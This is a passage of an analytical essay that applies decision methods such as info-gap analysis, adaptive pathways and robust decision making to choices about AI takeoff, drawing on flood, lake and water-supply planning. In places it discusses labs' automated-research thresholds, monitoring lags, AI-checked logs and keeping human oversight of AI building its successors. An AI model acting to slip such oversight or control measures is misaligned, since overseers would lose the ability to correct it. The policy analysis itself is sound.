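Sniedovich grants that solid data can sometimes justify the starting estimate, but says such cases don't count as severe uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of how Ben-Haim advertises the theory. It is less of an obstacle for someone preparing for takeoff, because a deeply uncertain problem can contain smaller decisions for which there is a trusted estimate and a firm requirement.

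Suppose a company used to finish a new model every six months, and its safety team needs three months to test each one. The team must finish testing one model before the next arrives. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. If new models also arrive 1.9 times as fast, one arrives every 3.2 months, and the team just keeps up. It falls behind once the factor exceeds 2, so the plan tolerates an error of only 0.1 in the estimate, which is far too little given that METR's confidence interval went up to 2.8. If the team could test a model in two months, the plan would tolerate an error of 1.1, enough to cover the whole interval and the factor of 3 that METR said would not surprise it.

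The info-gap calculation is useful here because METR's measurements provide both an estimate and some idea of how wrong it could be. An analyst would have neither for the company's choice between preparing and stopping. The analyst would also have to defend the requirement, since raising it from 60 to 66 changes the top-ranked option from Stop now to Prepare. The analyst can still report the range of c over which each option passes, at several requirements, without ranking the options.

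## Plans that change course when a trigger is reached

The methods so far treat the choice between Proceed, Prepare and Stop now as a one-time decision. A company can instead decide what to do first and agree in advance on what would make it change course, which planners call adaptive planning. They act now on whatever they will need soon, avoid steps that would close off later options, and set a trigger, a measured value at which they switch to a different plan. Prepare with a stopping rule is a plan of this kind, and its 55 points under an intelligence explosion depend on the trigger working.

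### Working back from the point of failure

The best-known version of the method comes from the Netherlands, where about a quarter of the land lies below sea level and flood defences take decades to build. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. For each possible measure, planners identify the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal, called its adaptation tipping point. They then list the measures that could replace it at that point and those that could follow later. The result looks like a metro map, with stations where planners can switch from one measure to another. A cheap first measure may be a poor choice if it soon reaches its tipping point and no other measure can then replace it.

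A tipping point is an amount of change, not a date. Suppose a dyke is high enough until the sea rises 50 centimetres. Someone who expects it to rise 5 millimetres a year thinks the dyke will last 100 years, and someone who expects 10 millimetres a year thinks it will last 50. They can still agree on what the dyke can withstand and what should replace it.

They can't ignore the speed altogether, because the replacement takes time. The plan works only if

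warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

where the warning time runs from the moment the sea reaches the trigger to the moment the dyke is too low. If detecting, deciding and building take 20 years together, the trigger has to be at 40 centimetres or lower for the slow rise and at 30 or lower for the fast one. Planners who don't know the speed should choose 30. If the sea then rises slowly, they will start building 20 years earlier than necessary. They still don't know how fast the sea will rise, but they know roughly what a wrong guess would cost them.

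### The Thames Estuary

London has had a flood plan like this since 2012. According to the British government's guidance page *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The Environment Agency runs the plan and monitors ten indicators. These range from sea level and river flows to the number of people and the amount of property in the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

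The Agency's ten-year review found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster. In 2023 it changed some of the plan's dates. The table combines the deadlines in *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) with those in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
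|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to protect London at the end of the century | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

The revised plan keeps the deadline for the Barrier itself but requires the decision 10 years earlier, which leaves 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and the finished work. The Environment Agency also kept every option for replacing the Barrier open until the decision is due. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost £16.2 billion up to 2100, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences deteriorated faster than expected.

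The Agency moved the dates with 17 years to spare, which is good evidence that monitoring can change a plan well before it is too late. It doesn't yet show that London will carry out the plan on time, because the hardest decision is still ahead. Unlike an AI company, the Agency has no competitors to lose business to if it acts early, and the sea rises slowly enough for reviews five years apart. The summary of the latest review appeared in August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2023).

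### Late signals and noisy ones

A change takes longer to detect when the measurement is noisy. Suppose climate change doubles the chance of a severe flood from 1% to 2% a year. There is still a 67% chance that the next 20 years pass without one, so planners who wait for more floods would probably miss the change.

Noise can also set off a false alarm. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of high river flows, and hardly at all the next winter. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) counted almost 200 closures in nearly 40 years, so about a quarter of them came in that one winter. A trigger based on one year's closures would have gone off because of a wet winter. Average sea level is a better basis for a trigger because it changes smoothly.

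AI research has no measure as smooth as that. Suppose a company wants to act when AI has doubled the pace of progress, and its estimates of the pace have a standard error of 0.33, about what METR's confidence interval for Anthropic implies if we treat the interval as symmetric. If the company acts only when the estimate reaches 2, it has a 50% chance of missing a true doubling. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to act at an estimate of about 1.46, but then it would also act almost a third of the time when the true speed-up was only 1.3.

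The company could wait for more data, but the data may arrive after the change it is looking for. Mowshowitz lists three estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, published within about six weeks, which rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then about 1.9. The last increase came from adding unreleased models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

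### The timing condition in a takeoff

AI progress can also speed up after the trigger, so the same trigger may give years of warning in one takeoff model and weeks in another. Suppose danger begins a certain number of doublings of software efficiency after the trigger. The table shows the warning time in months if doublings continue to take six months each, and if AI has fully automated research by the time of the trigger. The second case uses the two growth curves from the section on takeoff models, where doublings take about a month at first.

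| Doublings between trigger and danger | Old pace | r = 0.8, slowing down | r = 1.2, speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 48 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

If the company needs six months to detect the trigger, decide and stop, a trigger set four doublings before the danger leaves ample time at the old pace but too little on the other two curves. A trigger set eight doublings before leaves enough time on all three, though only just enough on the fastest. At the old pace, the company would reach it four years before the danger, three and a half years earlier than necessary. Someone who expects bottlenecks will consider stopping that early very expensive.

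The company can also shorten its own response time. If rehearsals and a decision agreed in advance cut it from six months to three, a trigger at four doublings would work on all three curves. This is less disruptive than an earlier trigger because it does not stop anyone's work early.

Actual monitoring is too slow for these numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, provides for a risk report every three to six months, each describing models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model crosses a threshold just after that date, it may not appear in a regular report for about seven months. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only once that determination is made. METR published its review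 of the August report 113 days after the date the report covers. On the fastest curve in the table, software efficiency would double more than four times in that time.

### What a late trigger does to the choice

Suppose the stopping rule takes effect too late under model C, and Prepare scores only 20 points there instead of 55. It keeps those 20 points because some of the other safeguards still help. If c is the weight on C and the rest is split equally between A and B, Prepare's expected score falls from 85 − 30c to 85 − 65c. The formulas for the other two options are the same as in the section on info-gap analysis.

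Prepare is now the best option only if c is between 20% and about 31%, compared with about 8% to 60% when the rule worked. Proceed is better below 20%, and Stop now is better above about 31%. Prepare falls 50 points short of the best option under C, while Stop now is never more than 40 points short, so choosing the smallest maximum regret now means stopping.

The company won't know in advance whether its trigger will work, but it can work out how reliable the trigger has to be to justify choosing Prepare. If p is the probability that the trigger works, Prepare's expected payoff under C is 20 + 35p. Judged by largest regret, Prepare beats Stop now if p is above 29%. Judged by average payoff, the answer depends on the forecast. Someone who gives an explosion a 20% chance, as Erdil did in the November debate, should choose Prepare if the trigger has any chance of working. Someone who gives it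 a 50% chance, which is close to Kokotajlo's view, should choose Prepare only if p is above 79%. Two people with these forecasts could argue more usefully about the company's monitoring than about the date of an explosion.

An earlier trigger is more likely to work but causes more false alarms. Suppose it would raise the score under C from 20 to 55, while the false alarms would lower the scores under A and B, each by the same amount. If C has a weight of 10%, the earlier trigger is worth having as long as A and B each lose less than about 4 points. If C has a weight of 30%, they can each lose up to 15.

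### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a trigger for takeoff itself, a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever have without it over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

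If compute keeps growing at its normal rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to progress three times as fast. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a factor of 81. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress.

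People who disagree about takeoff models may also disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its trigger, as happened in the autumn of 2026. The definition requires the company to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. It also requires a judgment about whether the trend will lead to greater acceleration, which is close to the question of whether r is above 1.

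In August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though the technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR replied that the models of 15 July might already have crossed it, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it by then. Brinsa reports that METR suggested describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between METR's figure of 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it can determine which side of a threshold a company is on.

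Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met it. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

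Letting expectations count toward a trigger is sensible when evidence lags behind events, because it gives the company more warning than a trigger based on observation, which tends to come late. But an expectation depends more on trusting a takeoff model, and outsiders find it harder to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

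### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic measures its own acceleration. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk reports and any development plans that depend on them. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its own risks with those that other developers create anyway. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. One of them, in April, reworded the threshold. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

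Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work that AI checks for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It also recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry, such as security that would probably prevent even well-resourced attackers from stealing or modifying a model, but does not promise to meet them if other developers don't. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

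Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but the company's trigger now leads to more preparation, not the stop that the payoff table assumes. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, and it has made some commitments that apply if its competitors do their part.

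Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, then wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December, it listed the July version as its current policy. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the earlier filing, the company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and is considering policy changes to preserve human control. An explicit rule requiring such oversight would be closer to a stopping rule than anything the threshold now triggers.

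### Triggers proposed elsewhere

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, either of which would require governments and other planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. One is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend following several leading indicators in real time.

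The first trigger is easier to test, although the choice of project matters. The second needs a definition of "50% of AI research". A company could count tasks, working hours or the value of results, and AI might do most of the tasks while people still do the work that limits the pace. Both triggers lead only to a reassessment, so deciding what to do will still take time after either one is reached.

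The measurements proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would help show when a trigger has been reached. The company proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessors. If those evaluators can publish their findings, it would be harder for a company to stay just below a threshold by choosing a convenient measure.

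OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI set the lower one at a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The higher one requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at the higher threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is closer to a stopping rule than Anthropic's plan, but the speed test takes months to confirm. If the faster pace had to last three months, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it could be sure that it had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 set one threshold at a substantial acceleration over the historical rate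 of AI progress and another at AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

### Waiting for a trigger or acting now

The main argument for a trigger is that it avoids a stop that may turn out to be unnecessary. A trigger can also win support from people who disagree about forecasts, because those who expect an explosion think a strict rule will apply, and those who expect bottlenecks can accept a rule they don't expect to apply. And a company that commits early can set its criteria for a stop before it has a powerful new model to sell and a competitor close behind.

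That last advantage disappears if the company can revise the rule as the trigger approaches, since stopping would lose it the most revenue just when the rule requires it. Outside enforcement would help, but a government also needs to know what evidence should prompt it to act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared major AI laws and frameworks and found that they provide for changes without specifying what information should lead to one. For example, it is unclear what evidence would make the European Union add a system to its list of high-risk uses. Kolt et al. don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every case have limits of their own. A compromise would be to fix the trigger and a deadline for deciding, but let regulators choose the response.

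Kolt and colleagues also argue that intervention can become less effective as information improves. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when the evidence is poorest. Intervention in AI could also become less effective if a model's weights have already been copied, or if AI already does the research that a company would use to judge whether AI is safe. A trigger also covers only what somebody measures. A dangerous model could appear while the overall pace stayed normal, and Anthropic's threshold would not be reached, which is one reason the company has separate thresholds for other risks.

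These objections are reasons not to delay every precaution until a trigger is reached, but they don't show that a company should stop now. The timing condition applies to each precaution separately. A company that can halt a training run within a day can use a late trigger for that step. Security against the best-resourced attackers may take years to develop, so a company should start work on it long before it needs that protection. Anthropic had launched its most ambitious security projects by April 2026, months before it announced that it had met the threshold they were meant for. An international agreement to slow down would probably take longer still, because governments have to negotiate it and find ways to check compliance. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, waiting for any future measurement may leave too little time to begin those talks.

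## What happened when the methods were tried on the same problem

Most of the cases so far involved only one method. A few researchers have applied several methods to the same problem, which lets us see whether the choice of method changes the decision. Of these problems, the one most like takeoff involves a polluted lake.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), Lempert and Collins imagine a town beside a clear lake. Development brings income but adds phosphorus to the water, and above some unknown concentration the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps for good. Lempert and Collins compare the plan with the highest expected value, a precautionary approach, and three kinds of robust plan. The first kind gives up some expected value to depend less on assumptions, the second performs acceptably across many possible futures, and the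 third keeps options open.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university course, reconstructs the model. If X is this year's phosphorus concentration, then

next year's X = 0.2 × X + natural inflow + the town's pollution (+ 0.25 if X has reached the threshold)

The natural inflow averages 0.1, and the extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. The town gains 1 point for each unit of pollution and loses 10 points for each cloudy year. Future points are discounted by 3% a year.

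The town's best estimate of the threshold is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.138, but evidence from nearby lakes allows anything from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town fully trusts its estimate, the best plan starts with pollution of 0.31. The lake begins at its natural level of 0.125, so in an average first year the concentration rises to

0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435

If the threshold is 0.3, the town has already crossed it. Stopping all pollution wouldn't help, because a cloudy lake with no pollution settles at (0.1 + 0.25) / 0.8, or about 0.44, which is still above 0.3.

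The town can learn where the threshold is only by getting close to it. In the model's equations, measurement error is 2.7 times its minimum at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold and 55 times at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the lake starts 0.175 away, where the error is 21 times its minimum, and a year later it has crossed the threshold. The plan still fails in the course exercise, which makes learning much easier by capping the error at twice its minimum. A trigger has the same weakness if its signal becomes clear only near the danger and the company takes large steps.

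The exercise also scores a much more cautious plan, which starts with pollution of 0.01 and raises it by at most 0.01 a year.

| Plan | Threshold at 0.9 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the town's estimate | 15 | −311 |
| Cautious | 7 | −17 |

These scores come from the exercise itself, whose author could not fully reproduce the original results and had to read the cautious plan's settings off a chart. But the difference between the columns is too large for small errors to matter. The cautious plan loses 8 points if the threshold is high and gains 293 if it is low. If these were the only two possibilities, it would score higher on average whenever the low threshold had a probability above about 2.6%.

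By the town's estimate, the probability that the threshold is below 0.44 is less than 1%. The optimal plan is therefore right if that probability is accurate, but wrong if the true figure is a few times larger. A defender of expected value can fairly say that the town should have used a wider distribution, and that averaging would also lead to the cautious plan if the low threshold were given a 5% probability. This is a good defence of averaging as a rule, but it doesn't help a town that has taken a precise distribution from its scientists and doesn't know how far to trust it.

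Earlier work on the lake supports the same conclusion. According to *The Lake Problem*, a guide to this literature, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically if they are unsure about its threshold.

Lempert and Collins found that their three robust approaches identified similar plans. They also concluded that a robust plan may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a rich enough set of options. The payoff table in the first section shows why the range of options matters. With a 5% weight on an intelligence explosion, Prepare scores only 2 points less than Proceed on average. Without Prepare, the only protection would be Stop now, which scores almost 23 points less than Proceed.

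*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as this exchange, in which a small decrease in expected performance buys a significant improvement in the worst cases. The paper uses this definition to compare decision rules in a model of the climate and the economy. People can disagree about what counts as small. The cautious plan for the lake gives up more than half of the benefit the town would get if its scientists were right, which seems small only compared with the loss the plan prevents.

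### Robust decision making and info-gap analysis compared

In 2012 Hall, Lempert and colleagues used robust decision making (RDM) and info-gap analysis to compare greenhouse gas emissions paths. They assumed that the climate may respond abruptly past some threshold and that people can learn about that response over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Lempert helped to develop RDM and Hall had used info-gap analysis on floods, so the team included an experienced user of each method. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* reproduces the abstract of a draft of their paper.

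The two methods disagreed more in Matrosov, Woods and Harou's (2013) study of London's water supply. The study compared 20 proposed combinations of new infrastructure under uncertain river flows, water demand and energy prices. The researchers judged them on measures including reliability, cost, energy use and the water left in the river. The two methods initially recommended different combinations. The researchers concluded that the methods complement each other, because using both showed how the details of each can favour particular plans. This helps an analyst, but a water company still has to choose which combination to build.

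In 2016, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues compared info-gap analysis with robust optimisation on a water supply problem that used British climate projections. In robust optimisation, an algorithm designs plans and tests them over the whole range of scenarios. Info-gap analysis led to more expensive plans.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten scenarios, ordered by their distance from the best estimate. A cheap plan fails only in the third, and an expensive plan fails only in the ninth and tenth. Counting successes across all ten favours the cheap plan, by nine to eight. Info-gap analysis favours the expensive plan, because it counts only the scenarios before the first failure, which gives the expensive plan eight and the cheap plan two. Someone with good reason to trust the estimate might pay for the expensive plan. Without such a reason, they would be paying for protection in scenarios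 close to a guess, which is Sniedovich's objection from the section on info-gap analysis.

The study can't show how much of the extra cost comes from this effect, because Roach and colleagues varied two things at once. They used info-gap analysis to rank plans that people had specified in advance, but let the algorithm generate its own. A search through many designs will often find something cheaper than anything on a short list, whichever measure of robustness the analyst uses.

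### Why measures of robustness disagree

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) proposed a taxonomy that analysts can use to separate such effects. It distinguishes how a method generates options, samples scenarios, measures robustness, and finds the uncertainties that matter most. They applied it to planning a city's water supply and found that these choices can lead to substantially different plans. Two analysts who both say they have found a robust plan may therefore mean different things by "robust".

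*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on how to measure robustness. The Australian research organisation WaterRA summarises three considerations that should guide the choice of measure: the context of the decision, including whether people care about results themselves or about regret; how risk-averse the decision maker is; and whether they care more about good performance or predictable performance.

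In the payoff table, each of the three options comes first on at least one measure.

| Measure | Proceed | Prepare | Stop now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 60 | 75 | 65 | Prepare |
| Average regret | 23 | 8 | 18 | Prepare |
| Largest regret | 70 | 15 | 40 | Prepare |
| Lowest payoff | 0 | 55 | 60 | Stop now |
| Highest minus lowest payoff | 100 | 35 | 10 | Stop now |
| Highest payoff | 100 | 90 | 70 | Proceed |

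The first two rows must agree as long as they use the same weights. Regret is the best payoff under a model minus the option's own payoff under that model. The best payoffs average 83.3 whichever option is scored, so each option's average regret is 83.3 minus its average payoff, and both measures rank the options the same way. This relationship doesn't hold for worst cases, so choosing by largest regret and choosing by lowest payoff can pick different options, as they do here.

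All the measures based on payoffs or regret also agree when one option is at least as good as every other under every model, apart from possible ties. Measures of predictability are an exception, because a plan that scored 0 under every model would have the smallest possible spread even though nobody should want it. Anyone who uses spread has to combine it with a measure of how good the results are.

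The measures can disagree only if one option does better under some models and another does better under others. Even then, they may agree if one option's advantage is much larger than the other's. In the two-column version of the lake, worst-case choice, largest regret and an equally weighted average all pick the cautious plan, because it leads by 293 points with the low threshold and trails by only 8 with the high one. Satisficing also picks it if the town requires, say, at least −50 points. But if the town requires at least 10 points, satisficing picks the optimal plan, which meets the requirement with the high threshold, while the cautious plan never does. Similar robust measures can therefore agree for most purposes but pick different plans when the requirement is ambitious.

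McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine. The results matched their account of when rankings agree. This is better evidence than a toy table, though three water problems can't establish how often real decisions depend on which measure is used.

Robustness values depend on the scenarios as well as the formula. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) returned to the lake problem and found that the choice of scenarios has a large influence on each option's value. The values can shift without changing which option is best. In the first section, listing steady acceleration twice raised Proceed's average by 5 points, but Prepare would still have won. A finding that a plan beats the alternatives in several different sets of scenarios is therefore more reliable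 than a success rate, and it is usually what a decision maker needs.

### The Inland Empire workshops

These studies compare the recommendations researchers got from different methods. RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California also tested how the people responsible for a plan react to different methods. The agency supplied water to about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports that the agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled wastewater. The agency was confident that the plan would work in the historical climate but had not considered a different one.

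*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops at which RAND presented the problem. The participants, whom RAND surveyed during the sessions, included the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and other community members. The first three workshops compared three ways of presenting the uncertainty, which *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) describes.

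The traditional version used four scenarios, which combined two climates (slightly warmer and wetter, or hotter and drier) with the agency either meeting or missing its goals for recycling and groundwater. The plan worked without trouble in the milder climate. In the harsher one, the agency apparently ran short of water in 19% of years if it met its goals and in 42% if it missed them. Participants could immediately see that meeting the goals mattered.

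The probabilistic version added likelihoods. Climate scientists had averaged 21 climate models, giving more weight to those that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the other models. The result was that winter rain and snow would likely change by between −19% and +8% by 2030. Planners and community members estimated how likely the agency was to meet its goals. Since climate models share some errors, giving more weight to models that agree can give the most weight to a shared error.

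For the RDM version, researchers ran the plan through 200 scenarios and marked those in which supplying water and covering shortages would cost more than $3.75 billion in present value over 35 years. That limit was 20% above the cost expected if all the agency's assumptions held. The plan exceeded it in about 120 scenarios. Using scenario discovery, the researchers found that high costs were likely when rainfall declined sharply, climate change severely reduced imported water, and less water seeped naturally into the ground. Together, these conditions accounted for 70% of the expensive scenarios.

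Lempert reports how participants rated two of the three versions:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| The results can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| It shows how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| It is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The second row is awkward for RDM, whose main purpose is to help people repair a plan. RDM did better on usefulness for planning in general, and it started a discussion about plans that adapt over time. The third row is a serious drawback for a method meant to help people who disagree. A manager who can't explain an analysis to the board may have to fall back on four scenarios anyway. Lempert gives no ratings for the probabilistic version, so the survey doesn't show whether the participants would have preferred RDM to averaging.

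A fourth workshop compared ways of presenting RDM results. Participants preferred a scatter plot, with one dot per scenario, to a histogram. Afterwards, 35% said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% thought its planners were more able to manage the effects.

The 40% is surprising because this kind of analysis isn't meant to estimate how likely the scenarios are. RAND had also included only scenarios in which rainfall declines, so the share that failed, 120 out of 200, doesn't measure the overall chance of failure. Some participants may have learned from the model how exposed the agency was and sensibly revised their opinion. Others may have seen a chart in which more than half the dots were failures and treated that share as a probability.

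Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) reports a recommendation from psychology to present futures as possibilities instead of predictions, because people may find them less threatening and explore them more easily. It also suggests that people with opposing views can reject a single forecast or distribution more easily than several distinct scenarios. Both claims seem plausible for AI, where one side can dismiss a forecast just by rejecting its author's assumptions. But the audience may still guess how probable each possibility is, and the guess may depend on how many dots the analyst drew.

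### What the agency did, and whether it helped

RAND compared the agency's plan with eight improved versions. In four of them, the agency would take extra measures immediately and make no further changes. In the other four, it would monitor how far its available water exceeded demand and take further measures if the five-year average of that surplus fell below a set level.

Adding this trigger to the original fixed plan cut the number of expensive scenarios from about 120 to 30. Investing in water efficiency immediately, with no trigger, did better still, and taking every available measure at once removed almost all the expensive scenarios. RAND warned that doing everything at once might use too much staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not count.

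According to Lempert, the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later if necessary. RAND says the agency also used the analysis to explain its plans to partner organisations. This is better evidence of influence than most of the comparisons provide, because the agency changed a real plan in the direction the analysis recommended.

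The water agency's case is weaker evidence that RDM was needed. The agency expected local measures such as efficiency to cost less than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce risk. RAND called this a fortuitous position. An ordinary cost comparison might have recommended the same investment, and the traditional scenarios had already shown that a hotter, drier climate could cause shortages. Stopping AI development is a harder test for any method, because an unnecessary stop would cause large losses and nobody expects a stop to pay for itself.

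The surveys can't show whether the decision was better either, because they measured opinions at the end of a workshop run by the organisation that had developed the method. Participants' greater confidence in the planners may have been justified, but it doesn't measure how well the planners would cope with a drought. None of the comparisons in this section followed organisations for years to see whether those that used one method had fewer shortages, lower costs or fewer regretted investments than those that used another.

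Such a study would have to be large, because an agency may avoid a shortage simply by getting enough rain. Suppose a better method reduces an agency's chance of a serious shortage over 20 years from 15% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 140 agencies using each method for 20 years.

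## Building such an analysis for AI takeoff

Nobody appears to have published an RDM study of AI takeoff as of early December 2026, but many of the parts already exist. RAND's scheme for the Colorado River, which separates outside uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and measures, helps show which parts are missing.

### The parts of the study

The analysis should include at least five uncertainties. Two are r, which determines whether software progress speeds up by itself, and σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for chips. A third is how quickly AI takes over research as it becomes more capable. In METR's eight-parameter model, effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 for AI to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73%. The other two are how hard it is to align AI, or make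 it pursue the goals its developers intend, and how far behind the rivals are.

The study should calculate the probability of disaster separately for each plan instead of including it on this list, because the risk depends on what developers do. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster for the same reason.

Dropping uncertainties that seem unimportant is risky, because they may matter under a different policy. METR found that the relative weight of labour and compute hardly affects when AI automates 99% of AI research, because both grow quickly in the model. A compute agreement would stop compute from growing, so the weight could then matter a great deal.

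The levers include limits on pace, better security, more safety research, disclosure and compute agreements. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes two of them in enough detail to model. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and have an auditor check the totals it publishes. It would then cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

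The study also has to specify how each limit ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI lets developers build up something they can use later. If a company may not train better models but keeps finding better algorithms, it can catch up quickly once the limit ends. If its research compute is capped, it still has the chips and can move them back to research afterwards. A simulation that stopped on the last day of the limit would include the delay but leave out the catch-up that follows.

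For the relationships, the analyst would run every plan through several takeoff models. A compute agreement is easy to enter into METR's model, which takes the supply of chips as an input. A rule about training runs is harder because the model doesn't simulate them. The AI Futures Model does, and its website lets people explore the effects of policies. Testing six plans in three models under 1,000 combinations of assumptions would take 18,000 runs. Computing power is not the obstacle, since the Colorado River study had more futures than that.

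The measures are where most of the gaps are:

| Measure | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Dates of milestones from takeoff models | Agreement on which milestone is dangerous |
| Benefits delayed | The same dates, with and without the plan | The value of having the benefits a month earlier |
| Lead over rivals | Estimates of how far behind they are | How they would respond to the plan |
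| Probability of disaster | Models with assumed risks | A tested link from policy to harm |

### From delay to harm

Takeoff models calculate dates, but a later date isn't necessarily safer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls practical risk modelling for AI fragmented. It argues that analysts need both scenarios that trace how a hazard leads to harm and estimates of likelihood and damage, because scenarios alone aren't enough to weigh trade-offs.

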